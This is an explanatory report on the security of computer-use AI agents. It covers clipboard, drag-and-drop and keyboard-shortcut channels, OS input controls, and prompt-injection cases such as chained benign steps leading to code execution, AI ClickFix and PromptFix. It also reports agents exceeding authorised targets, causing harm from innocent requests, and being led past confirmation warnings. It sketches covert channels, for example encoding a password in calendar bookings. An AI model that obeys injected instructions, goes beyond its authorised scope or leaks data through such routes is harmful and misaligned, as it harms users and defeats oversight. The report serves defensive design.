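After the full training, access to the command line raised the model's success rate by 3.2 percentage points and cut the number of steps by more than a third. Losing the command line would mostly have slowed that model down, but a tight cap on steps would make the difference in success rate larger.

A cap on rounds is much looser than a cap on actions. *OSWorld 2.0* ran the Claude Opus models on the same tasks twice, once with one action per round and once with several. With several actions per round, Claude Opus 4.7 used about 161 rounds per task instead of 318, but its actions rose from 318 to 597. It completed 18.2% of tasks, up from 13.9%. The 500-step limit applied to rounds, so the average task used more than 500 actions without reaching it.

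### The effect of removing one action

These comparisons add or remove a whole interface, or change how many actions fit in a round. None removes a single primitive, such as `key` or `scroll`, while keeping the rest, so they don't show how much an agent would lose without that primitive.

Anthropic's OSWorld figures changed after the company fixed a bug in the zoom tool, according to a note in the trade publication R&D World. This hints that zoom, one of the basic actions, affects results. But the same revision also raised the limit on the model's output from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), so the figures don't show how much the zoom fix contributed.

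How often agents use an action also does not show whether they need it. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, three versions of GPT-5.6 pressed a key in 53 to 63% of their steps. Nearly all of these presses were Enter, to confirm text the agent had just typed, and in many dialogs clicking the OK button does the same.

A direct experiment would run the same model on the same tasks, first with the full action list and then with one action removed. It would also need runs that remove overlapping actions together, such as `type`, `key` and `hold_key`. The model would need practice with the shorter list, because an agent that has always used keyboard shortcuts may do badly at first without them, and a developer could mistake that for a lasting limit.

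### Code execution from ordinary steps

Benchmarks of useful work reward an agent for combining simple actions, and an attacker can exploit the same ability. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), mainly on Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, but also on several unnamed products. In their threat model, the agent works in a logged-in session inside a sandbox, with a browser hardened against untrusted code. The attacker cannot access the model or the platform and can only supply material the agent will read, such as a web page or a linked file.

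The attack used prompt injection to lead the agent through a series of individually unremarkable steps, such as downloading a file, that together ran code the attacker chose. Jones and colleagues report that this can fully compromise the container without triggering any low-level alert.

Detection of this type of attack usually relies on finding a single step that exceeds its privileges. Every step here was within the session's permissions and plausible in its context, so a filter that judged each action separately had nothing to flag. The harm came from the order and purpose of the steps, which a single request to click or type does not include.

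Forbidding use of the terminal did not help much. Jones and colleagues mention guardrails such as an instruction not to use it, but a misleading page can lead the model to reinterpret that instruction. Even an agent that obeyed would still have a browser, which can run scripts and save files. Requests for human confirmation were also fragile, because an attacker could get the agent to treat a risky step as harmless and proceed without asking.

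The case shows that such a route existed in real products, but not how often an attack through it would succeed. Vendors have also changed their products and models since 2025. Even after such an attack, the container limits what the attacker's code can reach.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a finding from HarnessSecurity-Bench that agents that lose one command may also reach the same end through tools they still have. Whether an agent looks for another way depends partly on the model. When OpenAI tested its models on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A well-behaved model makes an open route less dangerous in ordinary use, but a model that behaves differently or that an attacker has misled could still use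 it.

### Harm from harmless instructions

An agent can do damage even when the user's request is innocent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a benchmark of such cases with 300 tasks in eight applications. It uses OSWorld's desktop and its mouse and keyboard actions.

In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by doing what seems to be a normal job. It might forward a document to someone outside the company without noticing the passwords in it. In a similar case from *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent published a software project with a secret access key that someone had left in one of its files.

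Ding and colleagues counted only actual harm. They considered an agent unsafe if it submitted personal information to a phishing page, but not if it only opened the page. Each agent attempted every task three times, and they counted the task if any attempt caused harm, so the rates are higher than the risk in a single run.

Most of the agents caused harm in more than 90% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 48%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

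The Claude agents did this harm in at most 15 steps per task and the open-source models in at most 20, while ordinary OSWorld tasks take about 30 on average. A cap low enough to prevent most of this harm would therefore also prevent much of the work people want from an agent.

Some of the harm took a single click. In the 50 pop-up tasks, an agent failed if it clicked the option to trust the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 44%. Allowing fewer actions would not help with these tasks unless the developer removed clicking. Withholding text entry might do more against phishing, where the agent usually has to fill in a form.

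Dividing the work between several models made the results worse. When GPT-5 planned the task and passed smaller jobs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which operated the screen, the rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues found that the smaller jobs hid the harmful purpose of the whole task, just as a single click doesn't reveal the purpose of a long sequence. They had switched off the system's separate coding agent for these tests, so the harm came through the visible interface.

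All the agents had the same kinds of action, so the rates don't show how much harm allowing fewer kinds would prevent. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues kept the actions the same but rewrote the harmless instructions as openly malicious ones. The rate of harm fell substantially because the models recognised the danger and refused. Most refusals came in the first few steps. Once an agent had begun a task that sounded innocent, it rarely stopped when the danger appeared on the screen.

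## How does the clipboard carry data and commands between applications?

An agent can copy and paste a whole document of any length into another program in about five actions. The clipboard is the most familiar cross-application channel, a path by which data or commands pass from one program to another. An agent without typing actions can still use it, because most programs also offer Copy and Paste in a menu.

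### What happens during a copy and a paste

On Linux desktops that use X11, a long-established display system, copying text does not move it anywhere. The *Inter-Client Communication Conventions Manual*, which sets out how X11 programs should exchange data, describes these steps:

1. The program where the user copies the text tells the display server that it now owns the clipboard. The text stays in that program.
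2. When the user pastes, the receiving program asks for the contents in a particular format, such as plain text.
3. The server passes the request to the owner, which converts the text and attaches it to the receiving program's window.
4. The receiving program reads the text and deletes the attached copy.

The clipboard is global to the server, so any connected program can request the text on it without knowing which program owns that text. The server does not check whether a person chose Paste. If the program that owns the text closes, the text is lost unless another program has already taken a copy.

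X11 has a second clipboard, the PRIMARY selection. By convention it holds whatever the user last highlighted, and a middle click pastes it. An agent with no keyboard actions can copy a paragraph by dragging across it, then paste it elsewhere with `middle_click`.

When a user copies something on a Mac, the source app sends the selection to a pasteboard server that all running apps share (The Eclectic Light Company, *Copy and paste, drag and drop*, 2026). The source app usually supplies several versions, such as plain text and styled text, and the receiving app uses the one that suits it best. An agent may therefore paste something different from what it saw. For example, the styled version of a paragraph may include web addresses that the screen showed only as underlined words.

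Windows keeps one clipboard per user session, and any ordinary desktop program can read it. Wayland, the successor to X11, offers the clipboard's contents only to the program with keyboard focus, the one that would receive typed text. Clipboard managers, which store past copies, need a special extension to read the clipboard without focus. The focus rule stops other background programs from reading the clipboard, but it hardly affects an agent, which can give a program focus by clicking in it.

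| System | Programs that can read copied data | What the user sees when one does |
|---|---|---|
| X11 | Any program connected to the display server | Nothing |
| Wayland | The program with keyboard focus, and clipboard managers with special access | Nothing |
| Windows | Any ordinary desktop program in the session | Nothing |
| macOS | Any running app | Nothing by default |
| iOS | An app the user pastes into, or one with permission | A request for permission if the app reads without a paste |
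| Android | The app in front, and the current keyboard app | A brief notice if the data came from another app |

Clipboard rules on phones became stricter after apps abused their access. In *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* (Tsai, 2025), a former Apple engineer recalls that Facebook's iPhone app used to check the clipboard whenever the user opened the app, and suggested posting any web address it found. iOS has shown alerts about such reads since iOS 14, according to 9to5Mac.

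Apple announced a similar alert for the Mac in 2025, but Tsai records that it was still a developer preview in March 2026. A reader of the blog has since reported that a test version of macOS 27.2 disabled the preview setting.

Even if Apple turns the alert on, it may do little to restrict agents. By design, the alert doesn't appear when an app reads the clipboard after a person's input on something the system recognises as a paste control. An agent that clicks Paste supplies the same kind of input, so the alert would probably not appear then either. The alert is meant for apps that read the clipboard without being asked to, and agents usually work through apps that don't do this.

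Some clipboards extend beyond one machine. Apple's Universal Clipboard makes copied text available on the user's other nearby Apple devices, and Windows can synchronise its clipboard through a Microsoft account. Apple is to build a Universal Clipboard for Windows, according to an August 2026 headline in Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Pasteboard”*. If an agent copies a password on a laptop, an app on a phone the agent has never used may therefore be able to read it. Running the agent in a virtual machine that is not signed in to any personal account avoids this.

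### Drag-and-drop

Dragging a selection from one window to another transfers the same data without the clipboard. As with the clipboard, the source app offers the data in several formats and the receiving app picks one, as The Eclectic Light Company describes. A developer who disables the clipboard but leaves the mouse actions therefore leaves this second route open, and removing `left_click_drag` alone does not close it.

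On a Mac, a user can also drag a selection onto the desktop or into a folder to create a file called a clipping. Pasting cannot create a clipping. An agent could use this method to save text from an app even if the developer has blocked the app's Save command. A backup or file-sharing program might then copy the file to another machine.

Drag-and-drop is more awkward than pasting because the agent usually has to see both the source and the destination, which is harder in a harness that shows one window at a time. Both methods also depend on the source app supplying a usable format. PDFs often cause problems because text that looks continuous on the page may consist of many separate objects.

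### Secrets going out and commands coming in

The clipboard creates two risks. One is that private data can leave the application that stores it. For example, a user might copy a password from a password manager, and an agent working in the same session might then paste it into a web form. The password manager's access controls can't prevent this, because the user has already copied the password out.

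The other risk is that text from an untrusted source reaches a program that runs it as a command. A paragraph copied from a stranger's web page is harmless in a word processor, but the same characters pasted into a terminal can delete files or install software. The clipboard carries the text the same way in both cases, so whether it is displayed or run depends on the receiving program.

To keep secrets from leaking, a developer has to restrict what leaves the sensitive program, largely regardless of where the data goes next. Commands may come from any page on the internet, so the developer also has to restrict what enters the terminal. Restricting only one direction leaves the other risk in place.

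### ClickFix

Criminals already trick people on a large scale into using the clipboard to carry harmful commands from web pages into other programs. In the scam known as ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human. It tells the visitor to fix the problem by pasting a command into a system program and running it, which downloads malicious software. Often the page copies the command to the clipboard when the visitor clicks a button, before the visitor is asked to paste it.

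Palmer (2026) explains in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* that the scam gets past many security tools because the victim enters the command personally, so the tools classify it as legitimate. No program has to break a rule, because the browser is allowed to write to the clipboard, the user is allowed to paste, and the terminal is allowed to run what it receives.

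Several security companies report that ClickFix is common and growing:

- ESET (2026) detected it more than twice as often in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025.
- The security firm ReliaQuest found that it was the leading way of delivering malware between March and May 2026, according to Palmer.
- It made up 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts traced an attacker's first way in during 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026).
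- Malware, mostly delivered by ClickFix, began 19% of the ransomware cases in Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) for the third quarter.

These companies count different things among their own customers, so their percentages are not comparable. Their figures cover attacks on people, and none of the companies gives a rate for computer-use agents.

In May 2025, a security researcher tried the scam on an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes a web page, modelled on the criminals' pages, that put a command on the clipboard and then displayed instructions for running it. The agent followed the instructions and ran the command. It rarely refused, and small changes to the page's wording removed nearly all refusals.

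In another version, the researcher displayed the command as text and asked the agent to type it into the terminal. This also worked well, so disabling the clipboard would not have protected that agent. The post shows that an agent could fall for the scam, but it gives no success rates. The model is also several generations old, and current models may fall for the scam much less often.

The security company Guardio built a variant for AI browsers called PromptFix. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a fake human-verification page that contains hidden instructions for the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* recounts a scenario in which a message that seems to come from the user's doctor links to blood test results. The agent follows the link, finds the verification page and triggers a malicious download. The attack deceives the agent instead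 of the user, who may see none of it.

When someone who rarely uses Terminal pastes in a command copied from a website, chat agent, or messaging or email app, macOS may stop the paste and warn of possible malware, according to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*. The user can override this warning by clicking Paste Anyway. If macOS recognises known malware, it blocks the command outright.

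The warning gives a person a moment to think. An agent that already believes what the page says might treat the warning as another dialog to dismiss, and if it is allowed to click in Terminal, it can click Paste Anyway. The outright block is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it covers only malware that Apple already knows about.

Attackers have also found a way around the check. Palmer reports that after Apple introduced it, a ClickFix campaign directed Mac users to Script Editor, another program that runs commands. The scam otherwise worked much the same way, including its use of the clipboard.

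### The agent as a clipboard

An agent can copy text without the system clipboard. It can read a document in its screenshots, keep the words in its context (the text and images the model is working from), and type them into another program. The operating system registers one program drawing on the screen and another receiving keystrokes, but no transfer between them.

Suppose an agent has to move a 10,000-character document into an email. The following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

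- Each screen shows 2,500 characters.
- A token covers four characters.
- A screenshot adds 1,600 tokens to what the model reads.
- Each action request takes 100 tokens to write, apart from any text it types.

To paste, the agent clicks in the document, selects everything, copies it, clicks in the email and pastes, then takes a screenshot to check the result. To retype the document, it takes four screenshots with three scrolls between them, clicks in the email, types everything in one request and takes a final screenshot.

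| Method | Actions | Tokens the model writes | Tokens from screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste | 6 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Retype with `type` | 10 | 3,500 | 8,000 |
| Retype by clicking an on-screen keyboard | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | at least 8,000 |

Without the clipboard, the job takes four more actions, and the model has to write about six times as much. This is a small obstacle, and a cap of 20 actions would still allow the job. The obstacle grows with the length of the text, because retyping takes more work with every page and pasting does not. Removing the text-entry actions as well has a far larger effect, as the last row of the table shows.

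Retyping can also introduce mistakes. If the model gets each character wrong independently with probability *e*, it copies *n* characters perfectly with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The true rate varies with the model and the text, so the table shows three possible rates.

| Error rate per character | Expected errors in 10,000 characters | Chance of a perfect document | Chance of a perfect 40-character password |
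|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.96% |

Errors therefore protect secrets only weakly. A confidential memo with ten typing errors is still readable, whereas a long computer program may stop working after one wrong character. The agent usually reproduces short secrets, such as passwords and account numbers, correctly. Random strings may be harder to read than ordinary words, but the agent can zoom in and check them.

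Unlike a clipboard, the agent can also summarise the memo in one sentence, translate it or replace the names with initials. A filter that searches outgoing mail for passages from the original would then find nothing. But an agent can carry only what it has seen and can express in words. It can't retype a video, and it would probably lose the formulas behind a spreadsheet unless it opened the cells one by one. Blocking the clipboard, drag-and-drop and file attachments can therefore be a real restriction on moving such material.

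Limiting what the agent sees reduces the data it can carry between applications. Anthropic's screen-control software hides other apps while Claude works and leaves the user's own terminal window out of the screenshots. Text in those windows does not enter the model's context unless the agent finds it elsewhere.

In a preview of macOS 27.3, Apple lets users select the individual apps that a controlling program, such as an agent, may operate (Tsai, 2026, *System & App Protection Override*). But a permitted app can still show the agent data from elsewhere, and Tsai notes that controlling other apps gives indirect access to some protected data.

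### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants it to do its job without leaking the data to the program's owner or anyone else. Lampson called this the confinement problem, and showed that data can still leak after the customer blocks the obvious routes.

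The program could write the data to a permanent file that its owner can read. If the customer forbids that, it could use a temporary file or send a message to another running program. It could also hide data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. It could signal by locking and unlocking a file while another program keeps trying to open it, with a failed attempt standing for 1 and a successful one for 0. Or it could vary how heavily it uses the processor, so that others notice the machine slowing down and speeding up. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this last one, which nobody designed to carry information.

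Confining information means applying the cut condition to it, so closing one channel does little while others stay open. Blocking the clipboard removes a fast channel, but the agent can still read the data and retype it with modest extra effort.

The covert routes on a desktop are slow but fast enough to leak a password. Suppose an agent is only allowed to book meetings in a calendar that an outsider can see, and each booking can go in any of 1,024 time slots. Each choice of slot carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A password of 14 characters drawn from an 80-key keyboard contains about 88 bits, so the agent could reveal it with nine bookings, which would look like ordinary meetings in the log. The agent and the outsider would have to share a code, but an attacker could supply one through a prompt injection.

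Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He added that if it calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too. An agent in a sealed virtual machine can meet this condition, but one that has to send email cannot, because the message is a legitimate way out. The customer can inspect the message, but an inspector may miss information hidden in an unfamiliar code.

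### What each defence stops

A product can separate permission to read the clipboard from permission to write to it. An agent with only write access can leave a paragraph for the user to paste, but it cannot see a password the user copied earlier. With only read access, it can examine an error message the user copied but cannot plant a command for the user to paste by mistake. Anthropic's software lists clipboard access as an extra permission when it asks the user to approve apps for a session.

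Such grants cover the agent's direct access to the clipboard. If the agent chooses Copy from an application's Edit menu, the application writes to the clipboard using its own access, so the harness would also have to block the menu command and the equivalent keyboard shortcuts.

A boundary around the whole machine is harder to get around. VirtualBox, a program for running virtual machines, lets the user share the clipboard in both directions, in only one, or not at all, and has the same settings for drag-and-drop. If the user allows copying only into the virtual machine, the agent can't use the menus inside it to put text on the user's own clipboard. The agent can still copy between programs within the virtual machine and send data over any network connection it has.

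Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation, makes the user approve each transfer. It runs groups of applications in separate virtual machines called qubes, each with its own clipboard. To move text, the user:

1. copies it normally in the first qube;
2. gives a special command that puts it on a global clipboard;
3. selects a window in the second qube and gives another special command, which delivers the text there and empties the global clipboard;
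4. pastes it normally.

A trusted part of the system outside the qubes receives the two special commands from the physical keyboard, so programs inside a qube cannot issue them. An agent in one qube therefore cannot use the clipboard to take data from another qube or send a command to it without a person's help. An agent that operates the whole desktop from the trusted part can issue the two special commands itself, which removes this protection. The procedure also does not check what the text says, so a person deceived by a ClickFix page could still copy the malicious command into another qube.

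Another approach attaches a sensitivity label, such as "confidential", to the data. Solaris Trusted Extensions, an operating system for organisations that handle classified material, gives every window a label. When a user pastes between windows with different labels, the system either blocks the paste or asks an authorised user to confirm it. This can stop an agent from pasting a secret report into a public web form, even if every action involved is on the agent's permitted list.

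Labels work only where software preserves and enforces them. On Macs, password managers can use a voluntary convention to mark what they copy as sensitive, so that cooperating clipboard managers don't store it. A program that ignores the mark can still read the password. A screenshot also turns labelled text into unlabelled pixels, and whatever the agent types afterwards looks like new text.

To close that gap, the harness could label the agent itself. Once a confidential window appears in a screenshot, the harness would treat everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential and stop it from typing into a public form. This would cover retyping, summaries and translations as well as pasting. However, an agent that has seen even one confidential file couldn't answer ordinary outside mail until it starts afresh.

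Clearing the clipboard between tasks stops the agent from pasting content it copied in an earlier task. For example, a customer's address copied in the morning will not end up in another customer's form in the afternoon. The agent can still use the clipboard to transfer content within a single task.

The developer also has to clear every stored copy. macOS can keep a clipboard history for 30 minutes, 8 hours or 7 days and has a separate button to erase it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expands Spotlight Clipboard Settings in macOS Tahoe 26.1* (2025). Other clipboard managers and synchronised devices may hold copies too. The model's context also contains a copy, so the next task has to start in a new conversation, without any notes the agent saved during the last one.

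## What do keyboard shortcuts and system hotkeys reach, and can they be blocked?

A keyboard shortcut can act far beyond the active window, and if a key combination is blocked, an agent can usually still run the same command another way. In Anthropic's toolset, a single action, `key`, can move a text cursor by one character or switch to another program, depending on which program interprets the keypress.

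### The path of a keystroke

On Windows, a harness can produce keystrokes with a system function called `SendInput`. It works at the lowest level of the input system, through the same mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use, according to The Old New Thing's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), a post on a Microsoft engineer's blog. The function has no information about what the input will do, because higher levels settle that. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* describes the main steps:

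1. Each key has a scan code, a number that identifies it on the keyboard. Windows translates this into a second code that identifies the key's purpose.
2. If an application has registered the combination as a hot key, Windows notifies that application.
3. Otherwise, Windows normally delivers the keystroke to the window with keyboard focus.
4. That window acts on the keystroke, ignores it or returns it to Windows for default handling, which includes opening menus with Alt.

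A `key` request can therefore end up at any of several levels:

| What interprets the press | Example on Windows | What the press can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The focused control | Backspace in a text box | The text in that box |
| The application in front | Ctrl+S | The open document |
| Another application with a registered hot key | A combination that starts a screen recorder | Anything that application can do |
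| The shell, which provides the desktop and taskbar | Alt+Tab | Which program receives the next input |
| The operating system's sign-in component | Ctrl+Alt+Delete | The session itself |

A developer can easily overlook registered hot keys, because any application can register one, even while running in the background with no visible window. In that case, neither the agent's request nor the screenshot shows that the key press will go to that application.

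### Keyboard focus

A request to type or press a key doesn't specify a target, unlike a click request, which specifies a place on the screen. In a sample sequence from Anthropic, the model's output for one round contains requests to click at (640, 60), type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot. The text goes into whatever the click focused, but if a chat window opens and takes the focus just after the click, the text goes into the chat.

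Anthropic tells developers to stop such a sequence at the first failed action, but this wouldn't help here because the harness sent the text successfully. The agent can notice the mistake only in the next screenshot, which may be too late if the text ended with a press of Return.

Focus also determines what a key press does. Ctrl+Enter inserts a page break in Word but sends the message in Outlook. Even ordinary characters can be commands. In Gmail with keyboard shortcuts turned on, typing `#` outside a text box deletes the selected conversation. A developer who withholds `key` and `hold_key` but leaves `type` therefore hasn't removed every shortcut.

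If a person has to confirm important steps, Anthropic recommends checking before each action, not once per round. The person also needs to see which window has focus, because a request to press Return looks the same whether it will start a new line or confirm a payment.

### Modifier keys on clicks

Withholding `key` and `hold_key` stops the agent from pressing Ctrl+S, but it can still hold Shift, Ctrl, Alt, the Command or Windows key, or a combination of these while it clicks, drags or scrolls.

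Clicking with a modifier key held down can replace other actions that the developer has withheld. On a Mac, Control-clicking opens the same menu as a right click, so withholding `right_click` does not block those menus. On Windows and Linux, Ctrl-clicking a link usually opens it in a new tab, so it can replace `middle_click`. On many Linux desktops, dragging with a modifier held moves the whole window, because the window manager handles the drag before the application does.

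The agent still can't combine Ctrl with a letter this way, so it can't use the shortcut for Save, but it can choose Save from a menu.

`configs` only turns whole members on or off, so a developer who wants to keep plain clicks has to filter out modifiers in the harness. The simplest rule is to refuse every click, drag or scroll that includes a modifier key, as OpenAI's parcel-page program does for clicks. This makes some ordinary work harder, such as selecting three separate files in a folder.

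### Why blocklists leak

Administrators of shop tills and public terminals have long tried to block shortcuts. Microsoft's *Keyboard Filter* describes a Windows feature that suppresses chosen keys and key combinations on devices meant for a single job. Administrators can add their own entries to the feature's predefined list.

That list has grown. Microsoft's *Predefined Key Filter Reference (POSReady 7)* (2013), for tills running a version of Windows 7, has 35 predefined keys and combinations. The current list, *Predefined key combinations*, has 79. An administrator who copied the older list and never updated it would miss many of the shortcuts Windows gained later.

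A shortcut's function can also change. The current list still describes Windows+V as a way to cycle through notifications, but in recent versions of Windows it opens the clipboard history. Someone who left it unblocked because notifications seemed harmless would now give the agent access to what the user had recently copied.

A more basic problem is that most shortcuts duplicate a command available elsewhere. The 2013 reference notes that users can still close a window with its buttons after an administrator blocks the shortcut. For several system commands, it tells administrators to remove the matching menu item through a separate setting. In terms of the cut condition, blocking the shortcut removes only one of the arrows that lead to the effect. An agent that can click needs perhaps one or two more actions to get the same result.

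Blocking one key press can leave another that does the same thing. Two different key presses open the Start menu, and the administrator has to block each separately. The plus and minus keys on the number pad also need their own entries, because Windows gives them different codes from the matching keys on the main keyboard.

Users can also create new shortcuts that duplicate existing controls. macOS lets them assign a new shortcut to a menu command, and many Linux desktops let them assign a key combination to any program. An agent that can open the settings could do the same with clicks.

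A filter that checks one key press at a time also misses sequences of ordinary keys. Once a menu is open, a single letter can choose a command. People who cannot use a mouse rely on Tab, the arrow keys and Return to operate dialogs, so developers generally make their programs work with those keys. Removing Google's `hotkey` and `key_down` actions leaves these ordinary keys available.

An administrator can instead block a whole modifier key, which removes many shortcuts at once but causes more disruption. Blocking Ctrl disables the usual shortcuts for Copy, Paste, Save and Open, and blocking Shift prevents users from using it to type capital letters. Such a block would disrupt and restrict an agent with a mouse less than a person who depends on the keyboard, because the agent can find most of the same commands in menus.

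### Barriers in Windows

A check on `key` requests would miss an agent that clicks a blocked combination on the Windows on-screen keyboard, but Keyboard Filter would catch it. The filter works with physical, on-screen and touch keyboards, and it can recognise a blocked combination even when the presses come from two different keyboards.

The filter isn't designed to distinguish a person's keystrokes from a program's. Microsoft lists three supported kinds of keyboard but doesn't mention input created by other programs, so a developer would have to test whether the filter catches an agent's keystrokes. Microsoft doesn't support the filter in remote desktop sessions, which rules it out for agents that work through them. It is also off by default for administrator accounts. Some accessibility features and third-party keyboard drivers can interfere with it, and administrators can disable the accessibility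 features.

Ctrl+Alt+Delete, known as the secure attention sequence, has stronger protection because only the operating system can respond to it. Winlogon, the Windows component that handles sign-in, registers the combination before any other program can, according to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*. When someone presses it, Winlogon switches to its own separate desktop. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* explains that this helps protect passwords, because malicious software could display a copy of the sign-in screen to collect them but could not respond to the combination.

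A program normally cannot simulate the sequence with synthetic keystrokes. Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)* describes a function that can simulate it. The program that calls the function must run as a system service or carry the `uiAccess` flag, which requires a digital signature and installation in a protected folder. The computer's security policy must also allow it. These conditions keep most harnesses from using the sequence, but they protect only this combination and don't stop an agent from misusing a program that is already open.

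Windows also restricts which programs can receive synthetic input. It gives each running program an integrity level, which reflects how much the system trusts it. Under a rule called User Interface Privilege Isolation, a program may send synthetic input only to programs at an equal or lower level, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*.

The sign-in screen and the dialog that asks permission to run a program with greater privileges both have a higher level than ordinary applications. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* says that this keeps malicious software from simulating the user's input there. A harness at the ordinary level therefore can't press Yes in that dialog for the agent, however the agent combines its actions. This is a bound in the strict sense, as long as Windows enforces the rule correctly.

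However, the rule doesn't isolate programs at the same level from each other. A mail program, a browser and a spreadsheet usually run at the same level, so an agent that is allowed to use the spreadsheet can also send keystrokes to the mail program.

Screen readers and similar tools need an exception, because their users have to operate every part of the computer. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a program with `uiAccess` rights can send input to any window. A developer who gives a harness these rights to make it more reliable also removes the protection.

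When privilege isolation blocks input, the function that sends it fails without identifying the cause. A harness that doesn't check for failure may return "OK" to the model even though the keypress never arrived. The agent might then keep trying, and the log would record each keystroke as successful.

Developers can build their own filter with a low-level hook, a piece of code that Windows runs for every keystroke. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes one flag that marks keystrokes created by software and another that marks those created by software with a lower integrity level. The flags do not identify the program, so an agent's keystroke can look the same as one from a screen reader.

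The Old New Thing (2005) explains that a hook also receives each keystroke before Windows has chosen which window to send it to. To apply different rules in different applications, the hook has to determine the destination itself.

A low-level keyboard hook must process each keystroke quickly. Windows 7 and later versions remove a hook that takes too long, and its program has no way to find out, according to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function*. In recent versions of Windows, the limit is at most one second. If a developer's hook waits for an AI model to judge each keystroke, one slow answer could disable the filter and let every later keystroke through.

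### Linux and macOS

The two main Linux display systems treat synthetic input very differently. X11 lets programs create keystrokes and clicks through an extension called XTEST. *libei*, the documentation of a newer library for synthetic input, says XTEST offers no useful way to tell this input apart from a person's or to control it. Anthropic's sample environment uses X11, so a developer who starts from it should not expect the display system to restrict the agent.

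Wayland's core protocol does not support synthetic input. With libei, a program sends it through a separate channel to the compositor, which manages the windows and distributes input. The compositor can identify which program is sending the input and show a warning while it does so. It can also discard the input when a password prompt has the focus, or pause it when the screen is locked. In *RFC*, a mailing-list discussion of the design, Hutterer (2020) suggests that a compositor could also ignore certain key sequences.

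According to *EI Protocol documentation*, applications can't distinguish synthetic input events from those of real devices. A mail program on Wayland therefore can't block an agent's press of Send while allowing a person's. The compositor can block the agent's press, but it has no information about what the button does.

On many Linux desktops, a program has to ask the user before it can send input. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* describes a dialog where the user selects what to share, including input devices. The permission can cover one session, last until the application closes, or remain until the user revokes it. libei treats the pointer, keyboard and touch as separate capabilities, so a desktop could let an agent use the mouse but not the keyboard. The desktop would enforce that limit even if the harness had a bug, but the agent could still type by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard.

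A Mac user also has to approve programs before they can control the computer. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes an alert and a setting for each app. Anthropic's screen-control software needs this permission to click, type and scroll. The permission covers control in general and does not distinguish between keys.

macOS has long tried to keep software from approving its own requests. Apple designed macOS Mojave, released in 2018, so that a person had to click certain permission prompts, and the system rejected clicks made by software. But some older applications had an exemption so that they would keep working. TechRadar's *Security flaw in macOS Mojave embarrasses Apple ahead of WWDC 2019* reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in how the system checked whether an exempt application was genuine. Malicious software could use the flaw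 to get a synthetic click accepted. The flaw is old, but any list of exceptions creates the same kind of risk.

The mechanisms differ in whether they can recognise an agent's input:

| Mechanism | Distinguishes synthetic input? | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Keyboard Filter | No | Chosen keys and combinations |
| Secure attention sequence | Yes, only approved programs can simulate it | Ctrl+Alt+Delete |
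| Windows privilege isolation | Yes | Synthetic input to programs at a higher level |
| Low-level hook in Windows | Yes, through a flag | Whatever the developer chooses |
| X11 with XTEST | Not usefully | Nothing by itself |
| Wayland with libei | Yes, and the compositor knows which program sent it | Whatever the compositor chooses |
| macOS accessibility permission | Identifies the app requesting control | Control by apps without permission |

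None of these mechanisms recognises an AI agent as such. At best they recognise software, or a particular program that the user has approved.

If the harness operates a virtual machine from outside, the operating system inside may not detect that the agent's input is synthetic. The harness can use the virtual keyboard, which that system treats as real hardware, so privilege isolation no longer identifies the input as synthetic and the harness can also send Ctrl+Alt+Delete. The Linux kernel's uinput facility similarly creates virtual devices that are effectively identical to physical ones, although normally only an administrator can use it. A developer who relies on a virtual machine to contain an agent should therefore not also count on the system inside to identify the agent's keystrokes. Giving the agent an account without administrator rights is safer, because that limit applies however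 the input arrives.

### The reserved stop key in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reserves the Esc key for the user while it controls a Mac's screen. Pressing Esc in any application stops the current action, unhides the user's other apps and returns control to the user. Claude Code shows a notification about the key the first time it uses the computer in each turn.

Esc normally closes dialogs, so an injected instruction could otherwise tell Claude to press it and dismiss a warning before the user had read it. Anthropic's software prevents this by intercepting the key press, which can then stop the agent but does not reach the application.

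This protects only against the Esc keystroke. An agent with permission to click in the application can still click Cancel or Close, which many dialogs have. Return may be more dangerous than Esc because it often accepts what the dialog proposes, and Anthropic does not describe a similar rule for it.

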